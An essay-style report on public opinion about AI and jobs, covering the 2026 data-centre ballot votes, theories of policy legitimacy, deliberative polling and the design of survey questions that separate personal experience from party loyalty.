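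Much of this research predates ChatGPT, and AI is now in the news every day. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues tested whether people object more to AI or to offshoring when the results are the same. They used a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several features of a scenario at random. One person might read that a company had adopted generative AI, cut jobs and lowered its prices. Another might read the same story with offshoring in place of AI. Because the versions are assigned at random, any average difference between the two groups' responses comes from the cause of the job losses.

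The 6,000 American and Canadian respondents preferred AI to offshoring, and the preference was strongest among Democrats. Republicans' and Canadians' support varied more from one scenario to another. So at least some people judge the same job loss less harshly when the work goes to a machine than when it goes to a foreign worker. That fits Wu's argument, although preferring AI in an imaginary company is different from blaming immigrants for a job lost to AI.

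Magistro and colleagues also found that, in every scenario, people cared about price changes at least as much as changes in employment. The model above, however, has voters responding only to jobs. The government might lose few votes if the AI industry eliminated some jobs but visibly lowered prices. It could lose many if the industry raised people's bills, even without eliminating any jobs.

The policies people choose suggest that AI could still increase hostility to immigration. In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro divides respondents into "complementers", who expect AI to enhance workers' skills and raise wages, and "substituters", who expect it to replace people. Substituters were more likely to want robot taxes, which would address the cause they feared, but also restrictions on immigration, which would not stop a company from using AI. Some may want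 less competition for the remaining jobs, which would be a sensible reason to restrict immigration even if they correctly blame AI for the losses.

Substituters leaned conservative in this research. That is in tension with polls from 2026, in which Democrats are usually the more worried party, and Magistro calls attitudes to AI "still very malleable". Retraining was the most popular response across parties in both countries, followed by more regulation, so blaming foreigners is evidently not people's only reaction to AI.

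### Data centres, where the cost is local

Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed all the council members who had voted for a $6 billion data centre, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S*. All four steps of retrospective voting worked in this case because residents knew about the project and which officials had approved it, and those officials were on the ballot.

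On 3 November 2026, many more places voted directly on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and data centres lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Lundry (*Data Center Doldrums*, 2026) counted 47 measures, and the side favouring restrictions won 46. That side took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes overall and 77% in the median contest.

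Some of these votes overruled local officials. In February, the council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted in November to overturn all four rezonings.

The one exception, Harwood in North Dakota, is less of an exception than it looks because the words "data center" weren't on its ballot. About 75% of its 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could go ahead. Across all the measures, average support for restrictions was 76% where the ballot used those words and 64% where it didn't. Harwood accounts for much of that difference, since the second average would be about 69% without it.

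The results also exaggerate how unpopular data centres are nationally. More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so the votes took place largely where opponents had already organised. In an April poll of Ohio, 55% opposed a data centre near them and 27% supported one, so opponents made up only 67% of those with an opinion (Pluribus News, *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*).

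Whether people voted along party lines is hard to establish, because ballots are secret and the results don't record voters' party. But the largest majorities limit how far the parties could have differed. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% voted for restrictions. If half the voters there were Republicans, at least 76% of Republicans voted for restrictions, even if everyone in the other 12% was a Republican. That minimum would be higher if Republicans made up more of the electorate. The same calculation for the national total of 73% gives a minimum of only 46%, so it can't rule out a sizeable party gap.

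Other evidence also suggests that opposition to local data centres crosses party lines. In polls that Pluribus News collected, opponents led supporters by 21 points in Republican South Dakota and by 23 in Democratic California. In Michigan's August primaries, Abdul El-Sayed won the Democratic nomination for the Senate after supporting local moratoria, and the Republican state representative Steve Carra, a fierce critic of data centres, won his primary despite nearly $300,000 of spending against him by groups tied to a utility (Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*).

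Voters can also easily set party aside on a ballot measure. It has no candidate and usually no party label, so a Republican can reject a data centre and vote for every Republican on the same ballot. In the model, the share of voters who always follow their party would be close to zero for these measures. Job losses from AI aren't put to a ballot measure, so voters can respond to them only by choosing between candidates.

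The campaigns for office were more partisan. According to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Democrats in Texas made data centres a prominent issue all the way down the ballot. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption for them. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called on the Republican governor to impose a moratorium. Their victories don't show that data centres won them many votes, since so many other issues were at stake.

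It is also uncertain whether these votes were about AI. Lundry argues that voters were angry about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it they could see. But Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, quotes a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The poll combined the two subjects, so a voter worried only about her electricity bill could have given that answer. She may also blame the data centre for more of her bill than it has caused, because she can see the building but working out what it adds to the bill is another attribution problem.

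## Whether AI policy is legitimate when public judgements and experience differ

The council in Wilmington, Ohio, has to abide by the result of the referendum on data centres, whether or not voters were right about what the centres would cost them. Most people accept a referendum as a fair way to settle such a question, even when they lose. *Legitimacy* is the quality of a decision or government that gives people a reason to comply with policies they dislike.

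Some policies need more legitimacy than others, according to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*. People readily accept a rule that leaves everyone better off. Ending the monopolies in European services such as telephones and railways was harder to justify because, although it may have benefited consumers, it destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. Most policies on AI and work are similarly hard to justify, since they affect who gains from the technology and who loses.

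### Consent, results and procedure

Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* comes from consent and participation, when governments respond to what citizens want. *Output legitimacy* comes from policies that solve problems people can't solve on their own. A retraining scheme has input legitimacy if voters elected the party that promised it, and output legitimacy if it gets people into work. Scharpf thinks a democracy needs both, and that doing well on one can't fully make up for doing badly on the other.

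*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on what happens between the vote and the result. Officials should work efficiently, answer for their decisions, let the public see how they reached them, and listen to organised groups such as unions and employers. Bad procedure can ruin a policy, though good procedure rarely wins it much support. If a training company secretly wrote the rules of the retraining scheme, people would doubt the published results as well.

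Partisan judgements of the economy damage accountability more than consent. An election binds the losers whatever the winners' reasons for voting, and a voter who is wrong about unemployment can still know that they want AI companies to pay more tax. But Scharpf relies on elections to keep governments working for the common interest, and elections can hold governments to account in this way only if voters notice whether they have served that interest. Republicans became much less worried about people being unable to find work after Trump replaced Biden, so a president who listened only to his own supporters would have concluded that the problem was going away.

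Scharpf defines legitimacy by what people accept as a good reason to comply, so a programme that works adds little to a government's legitimacy if half the country is sure it doesn't work.

The parties may find it easier to agree on procedure, because they can settle the rules before they know whom the rules will favour. But trust in procedure is partisan too. Democrats and Republicans have swapped positions on whether the government can regulate AI effectively since the presidency changed hands. Overall trust is also low. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* cites Stanford University's latest AI Index, an annual report on the field, in which Americans trusted their government to regulate AI less than people in any of the other 29 countries trusted theirs.

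### What people want governments to do

Majorities in many countries want governments to regulate generative AI. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries in 2024 and 2025. Support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

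The respondents also said how strictly governments should regulate AI at work in scenarios where it had different effects. They wanted the strictest rules when AI cut jobs without making firms more profitable, and much looser ones when it created new jobs as well. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but answers varied with the scenario across the political spectrum, including among radical-right voters. Because these preferences depend on AI's effects, a government can't follow them without first finding out what AI is doing to jobs.

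Beliefs about AI are also fairly easy to change, at least for a while. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned some respondents to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The effect had disappeared in a smaller follow-up survey about two months later.

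A majority that holds after people hear either kind of speech is good evidence that they want something done, but much weaker evidence about which policies they want. Respondents chose from nine policies, including minimum wages, training and breaking up large technology companies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Few people felt strongly enough to act. About 43% said they would sign one of three real online petitions, but only about 3% did. The link came at the very end of the survey, so some of the others may have been tired.

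In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. They picked proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. Many pairs would have shared the same aim, so people must have chosen safety roughly six times in ten when it competed directly with innovation.

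Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety, and Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation, is out of line with what Americans want. They are probably right about the direction of the mismatch, but respondents in this experiment didn't have to give up anything to choose safety. They might have chosen differently if it had meant giving up a pay rise or a new medicine.

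In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents preferred government to private authority over AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference over AI at work. The experiment therefore offers less support for a strong regulator in the workplace. Yet majorities in the countries Sacchi and Buzzelli studied wanted an independent authority. These results are compatible, because people can support such an authority without wanting it to take decisions away from employers. Choices in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment depended on how risky and unpredictable people thought AI was and how much they expected it to affect them personally, while left–right ideology made no difference.

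The Canadian local politicians surveyed for *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* most often thought that technology complements workers, and favoured long-term responses. Their constituents were more likely to think that it replaces workers, and wanted protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after adjusting for key differences in the make-up of the two groups. A council could therefore, in good faith, offer training courses to people who wanted help keeping their current jobs.

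### Following public judgement

One answer is that governments should do what the public asks, even when most people's own jobs are safe. A secure worker who wants AI regulated may be thinking of her children or of the graduates her firm no longer hires. Battiston and colleagues found some evidence for this. The statements in their study changed the policies people wanted without significantly changing how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so concern for the country seems to have driven the demand for policy.

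Waiting for personal experience would also be a poor rule for AI policy. Most people who miss out on a job because of AI will never know it, and nobody has yet experienced the job market of 2030. Citizens who will bear the risk have a claim to help decide how much of it to take, and they can do so only before the losses occur.

Public judgement may come from the parties it is supposed to control. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels dispute the idea that citizens form views on policy and elect leaders to carry them out. They argue that most people choose a party out of loyalty to their social groups, then adopt its positions. They also argue that voters who judge governments by results do so badly, because they mostly remember the last few months before an election and punish leaders for events that no leader controls. The book's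 best-known example is a series of fatal shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which Achen and Bartels think reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about 3 percentage points.

If people's views on AI partly reflect what party leaders have recently said, a government that follows public opinion on AI is partly following those leaders. Americans' ratings of the economy suggest that this is a real danger, since each party's supporters rate the economy more highly when their party holds the presidency.

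Later research, however, has weakened the evidence that shark attacks affect elections. In 2018 Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall compared every fatal shark attack in American history with presidential results from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also shrank when they analysed it in other reasonable ways. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves had reported in 2011 that voters punish leaders for storm damage, but respond far more to what those leaders do about it, such as requesting or refusing disaster aid. Voters might likewise be able to judge a government's handling of a wave of AI layoffs separately from the layoffs themselves.

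These criticisms weaken the claim that voters punish blindly much more than the claim that they follow their party, which has plenty of other evidence behind it. Party loyalty may have less influence on opinion about AI so far. Political ideology made no significant difference to how people responded to Battiston and colleagues' statements, and the pessimistic statement affected mainly optimists. People rarely respond this way on issues where they have already taken sides. The case for following the public is therefore stronger on aims, such as how much risk to accept and whom to protect, than on whether the economy is doing well.

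### Giving experts and measured outcomes more weight

The public is often wrong on questions of fact. Only 24% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents knew that language models work by prediction, and about 12% could say roughly how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers, even when offered a small payment for a correct answer. American workers also seem to greatly overestimate the risk to their own jobs, and a government that budgeted for that many losses would take money from people with more urgent needs. A government that accepted the common habit of blaming foreigners for the effects of automation might restrict immigration and leave displaced workers no better off.

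Democracies already hand some decisions to people whom voters can't remove. Scharpf points to courts, central banks and regulatory agencies, which protect the public from temporary majorities as well as from self-interested politicians. An AI regulator with good data on hiring and pay could act on a fall in entry-level jobs without waiting for the president's supporters to acknowledge it.

But experts don't always have a measured outcome to point to. The Irish Times, citing the AI Index, reports that 73% of AI experts expect the technology to have a positive effect on people's jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Both figures are expectations about a result nobody has yet observed, although journalists tend to present the difference as a gap between knowledge and fear. A positive effect on jobs could also mean more interesting work for those who keep theirs, which is compatible with fewer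 jobs. People who understand AI systems don't necessarily understand labour markets, and many of them work in an industry that benefits if people welcome AI. Battiston and colleagues make a similar mistake when they call the public "overly pessimistic" about AI's effect on work, because most of the losses people predict are still in the future.

Experts and the public may not disagree much about what will happen. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts by academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030, economic growth of 2.5% a year, and a small fall in the share of people in the labour force, in line with demographic change. If the typical forecasts are this close, much of the 50-point gap over whether AI will be good for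 jobs may come from the wording of the question or different views about what counts as good.

Those views may depend on people's circumstances. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation. In Canada, local politicians were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits in communities where earlier automation had been widespread. This may be because they had seen its effects, in which case some of the optimism elsewhere comes from not having seen them. Other differences between the communities could also explain the pattern.

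Experts have a good claim to say what has happened to jobs, a weaker claim to predict what will happen, and no special claim to decide whose losses are acceptable. They also need consent to keep their authority. As Scharpf points out, a legislature can usually overturn an independent agency's decisions, or end its independence, if the agency stays in conflict with what majorities care about. Achen and Bartels have a low opinion of voters' judgement, but they don't recommend rule by experts. They would rather give ordinary people more equal power through the groups that represent them.

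Expert authority is more legitimate where the public has asked for it, as majorities did in the 11 countries Sacchi and Buzzelli studied. An elected legislature could decide how much job loss should trigger help, and leave a regulator to determine whether that much has occurred.

### Deliberating first

Others argue that ordinary polls measure opinions hardly anyone has thought about, and that governments should give people a chance to think before treating their answers as instructions. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Alice Siu (2025) objects that small groups at AI companies set the rules for AI behind closed doors. She is associate director of Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which organises the best-known alternative to ordinary polls.

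In a *deliberative poll*, organisers recruit and survey a representative sample. Participants then read balanced briefing material, talk in small moderated groups, question experts, and answer the same questions again. Partisans' views can change substantially. Colorado Politics (2026) describes an example from a book by James Fishkin, the lab's director, in which Democrats' support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21% after they discussed the cost.

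In 2024, 430 first-time American voters discussed several subjects, including AI. The table gives some results from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data on First-Time Voters* (2024).

| Opinion | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government should help prevent the sale or use of biased algorithms | 48.6 | 54.5 |
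| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 62 | 48 |
| Pay public university tuition for those who can't afford it | 66 | 56 |
| Don't repeal the Affordable Care Act | 52 | 72 |
| Satisfied with how American democracy is working | 29 | 58 |

Deliberation slightly raised these voters' support for action on algorithms and lowered their support for two expensive policies, so it did not simply make them more left-wing or more cautious. Their satisfaction with democracy doubled, which suggests that a good procedure can add to legitimacy, though being listened to for a few days might improve anyone's mood. Satisfaction rose from 38% to 72% among Republicans and from 26% to 52% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties grew from 12 points to 20.

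High-school students from 19 states and the District of Columbia agreed more strongly after deliberating that deceptive AI content should be illegal. Their average rating rose from 7.62 to 8.48, according to Close Up Foundation's *NextGen Houston Impact Report* (2026). In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were open to it with safeguards such as requiring the user's approval before an action. Companies including Meta and Microsoft took part in that project, so its results could more easily inform product design than decisions about how to tax Meta.

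None of these exercises centred on job losses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* came closer in October 2025, when 202 Americans discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing. But it concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, not AI that does the work itself. It had a control group of 273 people, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of that week's news. With 202 participants, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a small shift in opinion would be hard to generalise to the whole country.

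Better arguments may not be what changes people's minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people expressed during discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion would shift, which could reflect conformity. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, which suggests that reasons also mattered, but new arguments did not strengthen it.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection. If deliberation changes the participants' minds, people who didn't take part will often disagree with the result and have no reason to feel that it represents them. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* replies that a good random sample shows what the whole public would think if everyone had the same chance to consider the issue, and that it may be more representative than an election with low turnout. Lafont's argument seems stronger, because although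 it is useful to know what people would have accepted after a weekend of study, that doesn't mean they have consented.

An assembly can still prepare a decision that others make. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended a more liberal abortion law in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters backed the change in a referendum the next year. Deliberation also doesn't have to delay everything for years. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents approved 35 recommendations on their local government's use of AI over three weekends, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Running many such events cheaply would probably require AI moderators, and Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI moderation well.

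### A programme that works and is judged a failure

Suppose an American state with 5 million adults offers training to workers who have lost their jobs to AI, along with temporary wage top-ups if their new jobs pay less. The state has 5,000 places and 10,000 eligible applicants, so it holds a lottery. Two years later, 70% of those who got a place are working, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Because the places were assigned at random, the programme very likely caused the difference, which means 500 more people are in work. At $8,000 a place, the state spent $80,000 for each additional person in work.

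A pollster then asks all adults whether the programme has been a success. Party A holds the governorship at first, but Party B later wins it and keeps the programme unchanged.

| Group | Share of adults (%) | Call it a success under Party A (%) | Call it a success under Party B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A's supporters | 45 | 70 | 20 |
| Party B's supporters | 45 | 20 | 70 |
| Others | 10 | 45 | 45 |
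| All adults | 100 | 45 | 45 |

Only one adult in 1,000 had a place on the programme, so a poll of 1,000 people would include about one participant. The public's judgement of the programme therefore reflects almost no direct experience of it, and nearly half of adults change their answer when the governorship changes hands.

Some critics may have non-partisan reasons, since someone can accept the figures and still think $80,000 is too much. The lottery also provides no evidence about graduates whom employers never hired, who can't apply because they haven't lost a job. If their prospects have worsened, a Party B supporter is right that the state has failed to deal with AI, even if she is wrong about the programme.

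The 45% is also a poor guide to whether people want the programme to continue. Retraining was the most popular response to AI across parties in Magistro's research on Americans and Canadians, and a voter may call the programme a failure because she dislikes the governor but still not want it closed. The governor should ask people directly whether they want it closed. An assembly of residents could study the costs and the lottery results before answering, and its members might change their minds as much as the first-time voters did about repealing the Affordable Care Act.

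Party B's leaders would find it harder to dismiss a 10-point gain in employment if both parties had chosen the evaluators together and agreed beforehand that a 5-point gain would justify the cost. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce attempts this kind of cross-party work. Its co-chairs are Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican former Speaker of the House, and its hosts are think tanks from different political traditions. By contrast, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, which also proposes support for workers, comes from a task force run jointly with Nvidia. Its proposals may be just as good, but sceptics can point to Nvidia's commercial interest as a seller of AI chips.

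The governor would be justified in keeping the programme despite the 45% if the lottery was fair, the results were published and the threshold was agreed in advance. Party B could still win an election on a promise to close the programme, and then close it. Voters would have consented to that decision, and about 500 fewer people would be in work for every 5,000 who would otherwise have had a place.

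## Survey questions that separate experience from party loyalty

Between October 2025 and March 2026, estimates of the share of American workers who feared losing their job to AI ranged from 10% to 30% across four surveys. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 10% chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of agreement with "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI". In the Federal Reserve's household survey, where people could only agree, disagree or do neither, 20% agreed that they worried about it. Gallup found that 18% of employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% were at least somewhat concerned. Fear may have grown over those months, but differences in wording and samples probably explain most of the range.

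Better questions can show how much of a person's answer depends on party loyalty and how much on their own experience, though no wording will remove party loyalty from the answers.

### Asking the same thing about oneself and the country

When SSRS offered the same five answers to questions about people's own finances and the economy, the perception gap was 21 points, compared with 47 in the Federal Reserve's survey. A survey about AI could likewise use the same scale, from very good to very bad, to ask people about job opportunities for themselves, for the rest of their household, in their local area and in the country. The household question matters because a parent with a secure job may live with a graduate who can't find one. In 2025, 49% of American adults under 30 lived with a parent, up from 37% in 2019, according to the Federal Reserve.

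A common scale helps only if the questions are about the same thing. In the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE), about 1,300 household heads a month give probabilities from 0 to 100. In August 2025 they put the chance of higher US unemployment a year later at 39.1% on average, and the chance of losing their own job at 14.5%, according to Fortune (2025). But a rise from 4.0% to 4.1% would count as higher unemployment even if few people lost their jobs, so the 25-point difference isn't a perception gap. With matched questions, respondents would estimate their own chance of losing their job and how many workers in every 100 will lose theirs. The consistency test for own-job risk also needs both answers.

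SCE respondents' answers about themselves and about the country can also move in opposite directions. In August 2026, expectations of higher unemployment were the highest since April 2020, while respondents thought they were somewhat less likely to lose their own jobs than before, according to the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026).

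Party loyalty can still influence answers about the country even when a survey asks matched questions about personal and national prospects. Question order also affects answers, since someone who has just called her own prospects good may judge the country's by comparison. Randomizing the order lets researchers measure that effect.

### Events before opinions

Asking someone whether an employer cut her hours leaves little room for party loyalty to affect her answer, while asking her how AI is affecting jobs leaves much more.

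The Federal Reserve's survey shows how easily people give opinions about things they haven't experienced. In the survey, 44% of workers agreed that generative AI saves time in their job, though only 25% had used it at work in the previous month. Since 81% of those users agreed, about 32% of the other workers must have agreed. Some may have used AI earlier in the year, but many were presumably saying what they thought it would do.

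Questions about events also need exact wording, because surveys that define AI use differently could report different figures and all be right. The Federal Reserve's 25% covers one month. Over twelve months the figure was 39%, according to *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year, and its figure for February 2026 was half of US employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

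A survey that asked only about layoffs would miss much of what AI may be doing. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They weren't losing jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. SIEPR's review disputes this result, having found a slightly smaller rise in the most exposed occupations, and questions about layoffs alone could not help settle the disagreement.

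The Federal Reserve asks adults about looking for work. The share who started a new job fell from 15% to 13% between 2022 and 2025, while the share who applied for one did not fall. Among adults under 30, 15% were out of work at least partly because they couldn't find a job, up from 13% a year earlier.

The number of unanswered applications is hard to interpret on its own. If AI helps graduates send 200 applications each instead of 50, and employers hire as many people as before, far more applications will go unanswered. Survey interviewers should therefore also ask each graduate how many applications she sent, how many led to a job interview, and how long she has been looking for work.

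Questions about tasks can distinguish groups that a question about using AI would combine. The Boston Fed found that about 6% of workers feared for their jobs, both among those who strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive and among those who strongly agreed. Among workers who answered neutrally, who tended to have handed some tasks to AI, 21% did. Those who strongly agreed made up only 6% of a sample drawn from about 1,300 people, so there were at most 80 of them.

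People still forget events or place them in the wrong year, and nobody can report a job that an employer decided not to create. But workers can sometimes report that a job was left unfilled, if the survey asks whether their employer replaced the last person who left.

### Chances, causes and "don't know"

A respondent who answers "concerned" may mean that something is likely or that it would be terrible. A probability is clearer, and researchers can check it later. *Can Workers Predict Job Finding and Job Loss?* (Audoly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares SCE respondents' expectations with the rates at which Americans lost and found jobs. Balleer, Duernecker and Forstner (2026) made a similar comparison for Germany, using a long-running panel in which the same people state their expectations and later report what happened to them.

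People's estimates of probabilities can also be wrong. Du, Monninger and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles*, found that Americans' expectations of losing and finding jobs are slow to reflect real changes in risk, so surveys of these expectations may detect a rise in risk late. Workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues also seem to have overstated their risk because the question named AI as the cause. Asking first for the chance of losing a job for any reason, and then for the chance of losing it because of AI, would remind people that the second can't be higher than the first. Anyone who answers "50%" should be asked whether they mean an even chance or have no idea.

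Asking about plans also helps, because a fear that changes someone's plans is less likely to be just an expression of party loyalty. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that fear of losing a job to AI affected how much households expected to save.

Surveys should ask separately about what changed and what caused it. Liberty Street Economics reports that in the SCE of November 2025, 62% of people expected AI to raise unemployment over the next year and 11.6% expected it to lower it. Someone who thought AI would destroy some jobs while unemployment fell for other reasons had no clear way to answer. Gallup's 2025 question about job loss combined "new technology, automation, robots, or AI", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so people worried about robots would have given the same answer as people worried about chatbots.

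If a survey asks about a cut in hours separately from its cause, a Republican and a Democrat who blame different things will both report the cut. Separate questions don't make people any better at identifying causes.

A visible "don't know" option gives people an alternative to repeating their party's line. The experiments that paid people for admitting they didn't know suggest that many would choose it. However, some will choose it to save effort, and if they are mostly people with little interest in politics, the remaining answers will look more partisan than the public is. Pollsters should therefore publish the share who chose it. The Federal Reserve fills in missing answers with statistical predictions, which does little harm when fewer than 1% are missing, but pollsters should not do the same with "don't know" because it is an answer.

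### Following the same people, and varying the question

A panel avoids the problem of people changing parties between polls, because researchers can classify everyone by the party they named at the start. If the panel also records events, they can compare people within each party:

Change in national assessment = effect of party + effect of experience + error

Suppose the presidency passes from a Republican to a Democrat in 2029. The share of Republicans who rate the national job market as good falls by 30 points among those whose work hasn't changed and by 38 among those whose hours were cut. The share of Democrats who do so rises by 25 points among those whose work hasn't changed and by 17 among those whose hours were cut. The effect of losing hours is −8 points in both parties, even though their opinions moved in opposite directions.

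People who lose hours may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as the industry they work in, and some people drop out of any panel. The comparison also needs a very large sample. About a third of the Federal Reserve's 12,934 respondents in 2025, roughly 4,300 people, had also taken part in 2024. If 7% of them had been laid off, as in the full sample, that would be about 300 people, with perhaps 135 from each party. That is too few to detect an 8-point effect reliably within a party.

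The Boston Fed's question about losing a job to AI is one of the few AI questions that economists have asked workers both before and after a change of president. The share who were worried doubled from 5% in December 2024, a month before Trump took office, to 10% a year later. Nobody can say how much of that increase was partisan. The question was part of the Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE), whose members stay for a year at most, so different people answered each time. The SCE also doesn't seem to record party, since *Economic Expectations Grow Less Polarized since the 2016 Election* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019), written by the survey's own analysts, sorted people by how their county had voted. Comparing counties makes gaps between the parties look much smaller than they are.

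Researchers can test how party loyalty affects answers without waiting for an election by randomly varying a question's wording. One group could rate job opportunities in the country, another could do so after reading that many companies now use AI, and a third after reading the president's name and party. If the partisan gap is 15 points wider in the third group than in the first, the mention of the president caused the difference. The experiment wouldn't show which version is closer to what people believe, because many think of the president without a reminder.

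These experiments also need many respondents. If a survey the size of the Federal Reserve's gave each wording to half its respondents, it could measure a wording's effect on the overall result to within about 2 points and its effect on the partisan gap to within about 4. With the SCE's 1,300 respondents, the margins would be about 5 and 12 points.

### A model questionnaire

This questionnaire for the United States combines these choices. Every question offers "don't know" as an answer, and questions about the past cover the previous 12 months.

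1. Has an employer laid you off, cut your hours or cut your pay? (Yes or no to each.)
2. Have you looked for a job? If so, for how many weeks, how many applications did you send, and how many led to an interview?
3. Think of the tasks that took most of your working time a year ago. Does software or a machine now do any of them? (None, some, most.)
4. When people left your team, did your employer replace them? (Always, sometimes, never, nobody left.)
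5. How good are job opportunities for you, for other people in your household, in your local area, and in the country? (Very good, good, neither, bad, very bad. The four parts come in random order. A random third of respondents first read that many companies use AI, and another third read the president's name and party.)
6. Have opportunities at each of those levels got better, stayed the same or got worse?
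7. What was the main cause of each change you have reported, and how do you know? (A random half answer in their own words. The others choose from a list, in random order, that includes AI, trade, immigration, interest rates and government policy.)
8. What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that you will lose your job in the next 12 months for any reason? What is the chance that you will lose it because of AI?
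9. Of every 100 people in the country who have a job now, how many will lose it in the next 12 months for any reason? How many will lose it because of AI?
10. Do you think of yourself as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else? If you are an independent, do you lean towards either party?

Most people don't see the words "artificial intelligence" until question 7, so their earlier answers don't depend on what they think of it. The question about party, question 10, comes last for the same reason. A survey of an online panel could skip it and use the party each member named months earlier.

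Question 7 gives people a list only half the time because they mention technology far more often when a list suggests it.

### Reading the combinations of personal and national answers

An official could sort people by their answers to question 5 about themselves and about the country.

| Own opportunities | The country's | What this may mean | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | No widespread problem | Whether young people and jobseekers agree |
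| Good | Bad | Concern for others, gloomy news or dislike of the government | Local ratings, and whether both parties agree |
| Bad | Good | Losses confined to certain jobs or places | Occupation, age and area |
| Bad | Bad | A general slump, or a general bad mood | Whether people also report more layoffs and longer job searches |

People who are doing well but think the country is doing badly are probably the largest group in the United States today, and their answers are the hardest to interpret. If supporters of both parties rate their local economy lower than before, and more people say their employer isn't replacing workers who leave, officials have a reason to help people into first jobs. If only the opposition's supporters have become gloomier, and only about the country, publishing clear hiring figures would be more useful than starting a jobs programme.

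Officials could most easily overlook people who are struggling but think the country is doing well. A translator who has lost most of her clients to AI may live in a town where data-centre construction is booming. She needs help aimed at translators, since more spending in the town would mostly benefit builders. If she votes based on how she thinks the national economy is doing, she won't vote against the government, so officials won't learn about her situation from election results.

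When people rate both their own situation and the national economy as bad, the two answers shouldn't count as separate evidence, because losing a job can lead someone to rate the national economy lower too. If answers to the event questions show no more layoffs or failed job searches than before, high prices or party loyalty may be lowering both ratings.

The Federal Reserve could already produce a version of this table for finances, because the same people rate both their own finances and the national economy. The published totals for 2025 show only that between 1% and 27% of adults rated their own finances below "doing okay" and the national economy as fair or poor. Counting the individual answers would give the exact figure.

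### Reporting shared and partisan change for AI questions

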